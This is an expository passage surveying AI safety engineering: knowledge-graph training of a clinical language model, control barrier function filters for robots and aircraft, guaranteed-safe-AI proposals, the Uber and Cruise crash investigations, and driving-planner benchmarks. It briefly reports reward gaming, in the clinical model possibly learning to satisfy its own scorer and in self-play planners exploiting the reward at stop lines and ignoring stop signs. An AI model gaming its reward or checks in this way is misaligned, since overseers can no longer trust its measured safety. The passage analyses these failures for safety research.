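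A knowledge graph can also serve as a soft prior. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) used one to train a medical language model with 7 billion weights, then removed the graph before deployment. They built the graph, which has about 847,000 nodes and 3.2 million triples, from sources including Reactome and DrugBank, a database of drugs and their interactions.

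In each round of training, the model writes eight answers to a clinical question. A program identifies the drugs, diseases and other medical terms in each answer, looks them up in the graph and calculates a score:

s = H × σ(R) × (1 − D)

H is lower if the answer would push the body outside its normal limits, for example by raising potassium too much. R measures how plausible the links between the terms are, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. D is the severity of the worst interaction between the drugs in the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like a higher-scoring one and less likely to write ones like a lower-scoring one.

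An answer that recommends two drugs might have H = 0.98 and σ(R) = 0.95. If the graph lists no interaction between the drugs, D is 0 and the score is 0.93. If it lists one with a severity of 0.9, the score drops to 0.09. When a dangerous interaction is missing from the graph, the score therefore stays at 0.93, and training may push the model towards the dangerous answer.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the model on scenarios that experts had invented. The share of safe answers rose to 90.8%, compared with 69.5% for the same base model trained on 5,000 human preferences. However, an answer counted as safe if it scored above 0.85 on the same graph-based scorer that guided the training. A model can learn to score well on that measure without becoming equally safe in other respects.

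The researchers therefore also used a second checker, a set of fixed rules that shares no weights with the scorer. By this measure, the share of safe answers rose by 21.2 percentage points to 86.4%, and the two checkers' results had a correlation of 0.97. But the rules also draw on DrugBank, so both checkers could approve the same harmful answer if DrugBank lacks an interaction or lists the wrong severity.

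Five clinicians rated answers to a subset of the scenarios, and their ratings are better evidence because they do not depend on the database. The clinicians found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the model's answers, 14.1% of answers from the model trained on human preferences, and 9.8% of answers from a model that had DrugBank rules checking its output at run time, with up to three new attempts if an answer failed. In this test, the soft use of expert knowledge did better than the run-time check, perhaps because the graph covers much more than a list of forbidden combinations. Abdullah and colleagues have not tested the model on real clinical data.

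Removing the graph keeps the finished model simple to run but makes the errors it learned from the graph harder to fix. Correcting an error in DrugBank doesn't change the model's answers until someone updates the graph and retrains the model. By the developers' own measure, about one answer in eleven was still unsafe, and the finished system has no component to block such answers.

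## Robots with a mathematical safety filter

Abdullah and colleagues removed the knowledge graph from their clinical model before deployment, but robot designers more often keep the expert knowledge in the deployed system. They let a neural network learn to move the robot, then put a safety filter between the network and the motors. The knowledge in the filter is mostly physics, such as how hard the robot can brake. If that knowledge is correct, a theorem guarantees that the robot will not break the stated safety condition, whatever the network proposes.

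Many of these filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory and traces it to a result the mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

### Limiting how fast a robot approaches danger

The designers first write a function h(x) of the robot's state x, which includes its position and speed. The function is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when the robot is unsafe. The filter has to keep the robot in the safe set, which consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0.

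A filter could do this by forbidding every action that lowers h, but then the robot could never move closer to anything. Nagumo's result shows that h only has to stop falling at the edge itself. A control barrier function extends this to the whole safe set with a gentler condition, which in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. If h always falls as fast as the condition permits, then

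h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which comes ever closer to zero without reaching it. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there.

To apply the condition, the filter needs an equation for how the robot moves:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the action, f is how the state would change without any action, and g is the effect of the action. From this equation the filter can calculate dh/dt for any action. It passes on the network's proposed action if the condition holds. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest permitted action, the u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖². With a single condition, one formula gives the answer, so the calculation is fast enough to repeat many times a second.

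The proof does not depend on how the network works, so engineers can state what the robot will not do even if they don't understand the network's weights. But it does require a correct equation of motion, sensors that report the true state, an h that describes what people want to avoid, and motors and brakes strong enough that some available action meets the condition in every safe state.

If a small error pushes the robot out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition forces h to rise again. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage. This recovery helps if the robot has drifted over a painted line, but not if it has hit a wall.

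### A braking example

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at speed v towards an obstacle d metres away. It would be a mistake to treat every state with d > 0 as safe. A robot one metre from a wall at 10 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it can't avoid doing so. Ames and colleagues describe a way round this problem. The designers choose an emergency manoeuvre and define h as the smallest distance that would remain if the robot carried it out from now on. With full braking of a metres per second squared, the robot travels v²/2a before it stops, so

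h = d − v²/(2a)

If the designers assume a = 5 m/s², a robot moving at 10 m/s needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. The filter will therefore let it get no closer than 10 m at this speed.

The choice of α determines how early the braking starts. When the robot brakes at a rate b, the condition on dh/dt becomes

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, a robot still moving at 10 m/s has to brake at least this hard:

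| Distance to obstacle | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

With α = 10, the filter leaves the network alone until the robot is 11 m away.

Now suppose that water on the floor halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². The robot needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m to stop. If it has approached to 10 m at full speed, as it very nearly can with a large α, it hits the obstacle at

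√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) = √50 ≈ 7 m/s

A smaller α makes the crash less severe but does not prevent it. With α = 1, the filter requires no braking until the robot is 20 m from the obstacle, which is where a robot on a wet floor would have to start braking as hard as it can. It would still hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

In both cases the filter does what its designers specified, and the theorem remains true. The fault is an inherited error, like using the sea-level boiling point of water in a mountain laboratory. The filter used a braking rate of 5 m/s² on a wet floor, but that figure was correct for a dry one.

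### What a margin costs

The designers can fix this by assuming the worst braking they expect. With a = 2.5 m/s² in the formula, the filter keeps the robot at least 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, so the robot can stop in time on a wet floor. They can allow for sensor errors in the same way. If the distance sensor reads one metre too far, a robot on a dry floor starts full braking at 9 m instead of 10 m and hits the obstacle at √(100 − 90), or about 3 m/s. Subtracting one metre from h prevents the collision.

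The margin then slows the robot near obstacles even on dry days. With 10 m of clear floor ahead, the original filter permits 10 m/s, but the cautious one permits only √(2 × 2.5 × 10), or about 7 m/s. The margin also covers only errors that someone anticipated. If ice reduces braking to 1 m/s², a robot travelling at 10 m/s that starts to brake 20 m from an obstacle still hits it at nearly 8 m/s.

Flight tests have shown the same trade-off on a real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 tests of a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. A human pilot stood in for a learned controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. These were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the load on the aircraft and pilot.

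Their filter does not search for the nearest permitted action. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The program predicts where the backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft and sets h to the smallest margin along that path. It then calculates λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant. λ is close to 0 far from the limits, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limits, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

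The aircraft completed all 14 test scenarios without crossing the fence or the altitude limits, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter modeled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues say an extra margin or a more detailed model could eliminate these violations.

The filter was also more cautious than necessary, intervening relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing towards a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because λ kept rising and falling. Giving the backup manoeuvre more weight near the limit would have reduced the bouncing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

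### Safe but stuck

The theorem guarantees that a robot will not leave the safe set, but not that it will reach its goal. If an obstacle is directly between the robot and its goal, the controller commands the robot to drive straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the obstacle. The commanded motion has no sideways part, so the robot stops and stays there.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a robot with such a filter gets stuck. This can happen only at the edge of the safe set, at points where the filter's correction exactly cancels the controller's proposed motion. Some of these points are unstable, so a robot slightly to one side slides past the obstacle and continues. Others are stable and trap robots from the surrounding region.

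For robots moving in a plane, Mestres and colleagues show that a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of sticking points, and therefore at least one. Choosing a different α, or a different h for the same safe set, does not remove them. A filter can also make a robot circle forever or wander off without limit, even when the controller alone would reach the goal from any starting point. In a plane, suitable filter settings can prevent the circling.

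The choice of controller affects the sticking points. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) adjusted the controller and the filter's settings together by simulating many journeys and penalising those that stayed far from the goal. With one round obstacle, the original system had a stable sticking point that caught some of the robots. With five obstacles in a walled area, it had three such points. After training, only unstable points remained, and every simulated robot reached the goal. The filter was active throughout, so the safety guarantee still holds, but the robots' success in reaching the goal was only observed in simulations of a very simple robot, a point that can immediately move in any direction.

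In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found another reason learned controllers can fail. In their experiments, a robot arm had to put red blocks in a box while a person picked up green ones from the same table. The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns from human demonstrations and turns random noise into a short sequence of movements.

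Without a filter, the arm completed 77% of its runs but broke the safety rule in every one. With a control barrier function, it completed 43% (13 of 30). The filter often pushed the arm away from the person's hand and into positions that were not in the demonstrations, and the network frequently failed to recover. The nearest permitted action may change the motor commands only slightly and still put a learned controller in a situation it was not trained on.

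Römer and colleagues therefore designed a filter that changes the arm's speed but not its path. Before each step, the filter checks that the arm could still stop before the person could reach any part of it. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed. With this filter, the arm completed 80% of its runs and never broke the safety rule. The gap was wider in simulated tasks, at 69% compared with 4%.

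This filter's guarantee also holds only if the measurement errors, the person's speed and acceleration, and the arm's deviation from its commanded path stay within assumed limits. These limits play the same role as the wet-floor margin. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who moves faster than the assumed maximum.

### Training with the filter in place

Using a filter during training can also make it less disruptive, because the network learns to propose safe actions itself. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The filter corrected unsafe proposals, and each correction reduced the network's reward. The table shows how often a simulated robot reached its goal among obstacles in 1,000 random test layouts.

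| Safety method in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the network that had trained with only the filter did worse than one that had no safety training. It had probably never learned to avoid obstacles, because the filter had always corrected its mistakes before they had consequences. An engineer might switch off such a filter because it seemed redundant after thousands of safe runs, and the robot would then be dangerous.

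The penalty accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remains when the filter is off. Adding the filter during training raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could be due to chance. It helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, raising success from 87.6% to 91.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, but ran it without the filter because noisy sensor readings make a filter hard to use on a real robot. The humanoid steered around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where a robot trained without the method stumbled.

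These results are impressive, but removing the filter also removed the guarantee. The network's weights hold only a soft prior, which failed in about one of every 14 runs in the simulated test. Even with the filter on, the guarantee is slightly weaker than in the basic theorem, which assumes that the filter acts continuously. A computer acts in steps, and Yang and colleagues prove, for a simple model of motion, that h can then fall below its normal bound by an amount that shrinks as the steps become shorter.

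### Learning the safety condition from images

Some dangers are hard to write as a formula. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but no simple function of the bag's position predicts when they will fall out. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had people label camera images according to whether the contents had spilled, and trained a network to give each situation a safety score. A second network learned to predict from the current images how low that score would eventually fall after a given action. This prediction replaces h. The filter tries thousands of possible actions, discards those that lower the prediction too fast, and uses the remaining one closest to the action originally proposed. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

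An ordinary classifier works badly as the safety score because it jumps from "safe" to "spilled". Until just before a spill, all the actions look about equally safe, so the filter has no basis for choosing between them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalised steep changes in the score during training, so that it falls gradually as the robot gets closer to spilling. They also trained the prediction on movements the robot would make while doing its task, because a network trained only on very cautious movements gives poor estimates for any others.

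They tested four versions with 60 runs each:

| Filter | Spilled | Failed to lift the bag | Lifted it without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a cautious controller, gradual score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier function, abrupt score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier function, gradual score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the barrier function with the gradual score also helped the robot finish more of its tasks. The absence of spills in these experiments does not guarantee that the filters will always prevent them. A filter that let the robot spill the bag in 5% of runs would still have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 runs without a spill. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that relying on learned components rules out formal guarantees.

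The filter is still partly built in, because training the robot's main controller cannot switch it off. An engineer can also see when it intervened and what score it gave each action. But its information about spilling is stored in a network's weights. If the people who labelled the images missed some spills, the engineer would have to fix the labels and retrain the network, and could not just correct a number as with the braking rate.

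### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of structure from robots to advanced AI in general. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems, which may soon be at least as critical, should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to demonstrate that any system above a certain level of risk or capability is safe.

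The demonstration would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the warehouse, the world model is the equation of motion with its braking rate, the specification is that the robot must not touch the obstacle, and the proof is the theorem about h.

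The warehouse example also shows that such a proof can rest on false assumptions. A perfect verifier would have approved the filter that assumed 5 m/s², and the robot would still have crashed on the wet floor. The world model and the specification become the curated source, and any errors in them carry over to the AI. For a robot, these are a few equations and limits, but for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, the world model would have to include human bodies and behaviour, and the specification would have to define harm. Defining harm would be hard, since Nakamura and colleagues could not write a formula even for spilling sweets.

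Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model can contain ranges instead of exact values, so that the proof covers every braking rate from 2.5 to 5 m/s², as the margin did. An explicit model also lets outsiders examine the assumptions before anyone deploys the system. A developer who relies on testing also makes assumptions, but may never write them down.

This reply works well when experts know what can vary and by how much. It works less well when nobody knows what is missing from the model. Widening the ranges to be safe also soon makes a system useless. A robot that had to allow for braking as weak as 0.1 m/s², for example, would need 500 m to stop from 10 m/s. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with well-understood physics or precisely defined software. For an AI that acts freely among people, the rest of the proposal could be harder to get right than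 the proof.

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. One part of the programme was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning this required.

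Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled that part. ARIA (2025) explained that AI companies' models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive soon without a special team. The programme now concentrates on a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and on applying them to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

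The new focus suits the approach because programming languages have exact rules, so a world model of a piece of software can be far more complete than one of a hospital or a city. More capable AI should also make proofs easier to produce, and it may help draft world models and specifications. Someone still has to check the physical conditions a model depends on, such as whether the floor is wet.

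## Driving systems with written rules

A warehouse robot may need only one safety condition, but a self-driving car has to deal with traffic lights, cyclists and people who cross where they should not. No single formula covers all of that, so designers have usually divided the task into stages and written rules for some of them. Investigators examined two such systems after serious crashes, one in Arizona and one in California, and found no broken parts in either. Human error played a large role in both crashes, but assumptions in the software's design contributed to the harm.

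### Four stages or one network

A modular driving system has four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Designers can write rules for a stage by hand or train a neural network to perform it, and many systems use both methods.

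End-to-end learning replaces this chain with one model that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers do not have to decide beforehand which labels exist or what information one stage passes to the next, but they also have no list of objects to inspect unless they train the model to produce one. Many research systems combine the two approaches, using a learned planner that receives its list of objects from a separate perception stage.

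### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The car was a modified Volvo under computer control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

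The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then changed its label for her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
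| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

None of these predictions had her walking across the road. The software based its predictions partly on a goal assigned to each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

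The missing provision was much easier to notice than the missing line in the table of solvents. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without those positions, it could not calculate the woman's speed, so it treated her as stationary after every change except the last. Once a label had lasted long enough for the software to calculate her speed, it used that speed and the goal of a vehicle or bicycle to predict that she would move along the lane. The sensors followed her until the crash, but the design kept the prediction stage from using the full record of her movement.

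### One second without braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. If the hardest braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

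The delay was not the only limit on braking. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 m/s² and to increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Full braking would therefore have taken

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

to build up, which was more time than the car had left. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph.

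Correct prediction would have helped much more. In a simulation by Uber, revised software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and avoided the crash. The revised software keeps an object's history when its label changes and treats jaywalking as a possible goal.

Uber's design also relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the software did not warn her when the one-second delay began. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

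### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

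Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and made the analysis public in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined Exponent's timings with those in a report by Cruise's lawyers.

The robotaxi used a neural network to predict other people's movements. While the woman was in its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the network predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A written rule to do so would not have needed a prediction, and the robotaxi would have been moving more slowly when the Nissan hit her.

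The planner compared each road user's predicted path with the robotaxi's path, but not with other road users' paths. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, her predicted path and the Nissan's were already consistent with a collision between them. The planner did not account for this because neither path entered the robotaxi's lane.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the woman. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had time to stop. Exponent's calculation supports Koopman, at least for software that treated the first collision as a reason to brake. A braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit the woman, would have prevented contact.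 A robotaxi that waited until she landed in its lane would have had to react instantly to avoid her. The actual command came 0.25 seconds before impact, too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph.

### The programmed pull-over

What the robotaxi did next followed a written rule. In much simplified form, it was:

```
IF the car has hit a person or small object
   AND the impact was at the front
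       THEN make an emergency stop
   AND the impact was at the side
       THEN pull over in the outermost lane and stop there
```

The software applied the rule to the wrong impact location. It located an impact using the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

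This alone should not have moved the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a proper stopping place. The software inherited this error from a curated source. Exponent treats the wrong side as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor. Correcting either one would probably have kept the car where it was.

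As in Tempe, the software had also been losing track of what the woman was, but this did not affect its choice of manoeuvre because Cruise's rule treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. That is a safer default than Uber's assumption that an unknown object will stay still.

A simple check on the wheels limited the harm. The woman's body held one wheel back, and the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault. The software began stopping the car 5.8 seconds after impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Without this check, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

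The rule was based on the assumption that moving out of traffic after a minor collision is safer than staying put. This is often true, but the software had very little information about what the car had hit. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected only after it had begun to pull over. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

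### What the investigators could find

Both systems were fairly easy to audit because their stages left records. In Tempe, investigators could read the label and predicted path at each moment and compare them with the design. Uber could then change the goals, the tracking and the braking separately, and replay the crash to test the changes. In San Francisco, Exponent traced the error from the tracked position to the side-impact decision, the pull-over rule and the map. An end-to-end model would not have produced these intermediate records automatically. Investigators could still have replayed its sensor data, but it would have been much harder to find which part to correct.

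The records show less about what happened inside a stage. The Tempe timeline lists the software's label for the woman at each moment, but not what in the sensor data made the label change from "vehicle" to "bicycle".

Outsiders also depend on the company's cooperation. Exponent worked with Cruise's data, software and engineers, and the public version of its analysis blacks out most details of the planning and collision rules. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Its representatives tried to show a video of the whole event, but they had connection problems in several meetings and did not explain the dragging themselves. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

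Written rules should also make failures predictable. An engineer who read Uber's design could have worked out that an object whose label kept changing would often appear stationary. The NTSB criticised Uber for not managing such known limitations. The Cruise failure was harder to foresee because it required a hidden body, a wrong impact location and a faulty map entry at the same time. As with MYCIN's rules, the combined effect of the steps was hard to work out even though each step was easy to read.

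### A contest won by rules

The crashes do not show whether rules or learning produce better driving, because both cars used a mixture of both and nobody ran a learned alternative in the same situations. A fairer comparison comes from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which tests every planner on the same 15-second scenarios. In 2023, 25 teams competed in a nuPlan challenge, and a largely rule-based planner won.

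Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the winner. Its core, PDM-Closed, builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car in front:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired safety gap. The engineers choose a, the maximum acceleration, and δ, which controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. Suppose a car is moving at 7.5 m/s with v₀ = 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and s* = 10 m. With a gap of 20 m, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.69 m/s². At 10 m the car brakes very slightly, and at 5 m it brakes at about 3 m/s².

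One target speed does not suit every situation, so PDM-Closed tries several. It repeats these steps throughout the drive:

1. Follow the centre line of a route chosen by searching the map.
2. Predict that every other road user will continue at its present speed and in its present direction.
3. Generate 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions, which are the centre line and one metre to either side.
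4. Simulate each path for four seconds and score it for safety, progress and comfort.
5. Take the path with the highest score, or brake hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

An engineer can therefore see every option the planner considered and why it rejected the others.

The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios in which the simulated traffic reacts to the car. The last column measures how closely a planner's forecast matches the path the human driver took.

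| Planner | Method | Driving | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned forecasts | 92 | 84 |

The 23-year-old formula drove better than all three learned planners, although it was much worse at forecasting human paths. The learned planners had trained on recordings, in which the car is always where a human driver put it. Once a planner drives by itself, its small errors add up and take it into positions the recordings do not cover. The robot arm that Römer and colleagues tested had the same problem when a filter pushed it off its usual path.

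The team entered an early version of PDM-Hybrid because the challenge also scored forecasting. The hybrid's learned part changes only the path beyond the next two seconds, and the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so it drives the same way as PDM-Closed. The hybrid scored 90 overall, and the runner-up 87. The other leading teams combined learned models with hand-written checks or corrections, and the organisers concluded in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that learned planners needed such additions to drive well.

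The contest suited PDM-Closed in some ways. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles the simulator's, so it chose paths by nearly the same standard used to score them. The simulated traffic also follows the Intelligent Driver Model. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) changed how the other road users behave, the scores of the rule-based and hybrid planners fell.

A bigger limitation is that nuPlan gives planners a finished map and list of objects and treats both as correct, though the list contains some errors. Its scores compare only planning, not how well a car perceives its surroundings, and many of the faults behind the two crashes were in other stages.

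### Where the rules ran out

The interPlan benchmark tests planners on 80 unusual scenarios, ten from each of eight types, including construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. PDM-Closed's score falls from 92 on ordinary scenarios to about 42 on these. Poor predictions are not the main reason, since its score rose only to 47 when *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave the planner perfect knowledge of what everyone else would do.

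The main problem was that PDM-Closed's list of possible paths lacked good options. The planner cannot change lanes, and it fixes the list at the start. If a crashed car blocks the lane, all 15 paths lead towards it, and the best the planner can do is stop.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, filled these gaps by hand. Their planner, RAD, repeats its route search at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including lanes for oncoming traffic, and rewards progress towards the destination. It also has a library of manoeuvres taken from human driving. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, while the best learned planner in the same comparison scored 40. Adding that learned planner to RAD raised the score only to 74.

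The thirty-point gain is equivalent to turning 24 of the 80 scenarios from complete failures into perfect drives. It suggests that PDM-Closed scored low largely because it lacked certain rules, rather than because of a limit on what rules can do. But engineers knew which rules to add because they could see where the system failed on the benchmark. On the road, they may discover a missing rule only after an accident. Ghosh and colleagues also doubt that better rules can handle situations that depend on social norms or unclear rights of way.

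RAD's flexibility also makes it less predictable. When it detects a blockage, it relaxes the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the permitted area. This lets the car pass a parked lorry, but an engineer can no longer guarantee that it will stay on its own side of the road.

### Planners that overtook the winner

Several planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed on ordinary scenarios. The table, from Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, gives driving scores with reacting traffic:

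| Planner | Method | Ordinary scenarios | Unusual scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive with added rules | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | not given |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and the FlowDrive hybrid, with a shared safety check | 94.2 | 54.1 |

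Two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, lost about as many points as the rule-based PDM-Closed did when the scenarios became unusual, and they ended up with lower scores. These results weaken the argument, which researchers often make for learned planners, that rules cannot cope with unusual situations. FlowDrive also gained 7.6 points on ordinary scenarios when its developers added rules.

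Gigaflow, from 2025, is the clearest success for learning. It uses reinforcement learning and self-play, in which many copies of the planner drive among one another in simulation and receive rewards for driving well. It never trained on nuPlan's recordings, yet it beat PDM-Closed. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that another planner that learned from rewards, trained on 500 million samples, was the best learned planner on nuPlan that its developers knew of. Learning from rewards avoids the weakness of copying recordings, because the planner encounters the results of its own mistakes during training.

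Self-play can still produce a driver that breaks basic rules. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas from Gigaflow to train planners for streets in Tartu, Estonia. The planners got through junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to make way. If every other driver is a copy that yields, training does little to teach a planner to obey stop signs. A written rule could make the car stop at every stop sign it detects.

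Jaywalkers remain difficult for some learned planners. On scenes with jaywalkers, *G2DP* (2026) reports scores of 26 for Diffusion Planner and 44 for Flow Planner, another learned planner. In Le Large and colleagues' tests on such scenes, PDM-Closed scored 54, the FlowDrive hybrid 78 and Mosaic 86. There are only ten scenarios of this type, so one failure can change a score by ten points, and the order of the planners is uncertain.

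A newer kind of learned planner also writes out its reasons. Ghosh and colleagues built one, LAD, around a small language model. It produces about 20 plans a second, or about 10 if it first writes a few words about the situation. The text can help an engineer review a drive, but LAD can also plan without it, so an auditor cannot assume that the written reason determined the path.

### A separate check on the planner

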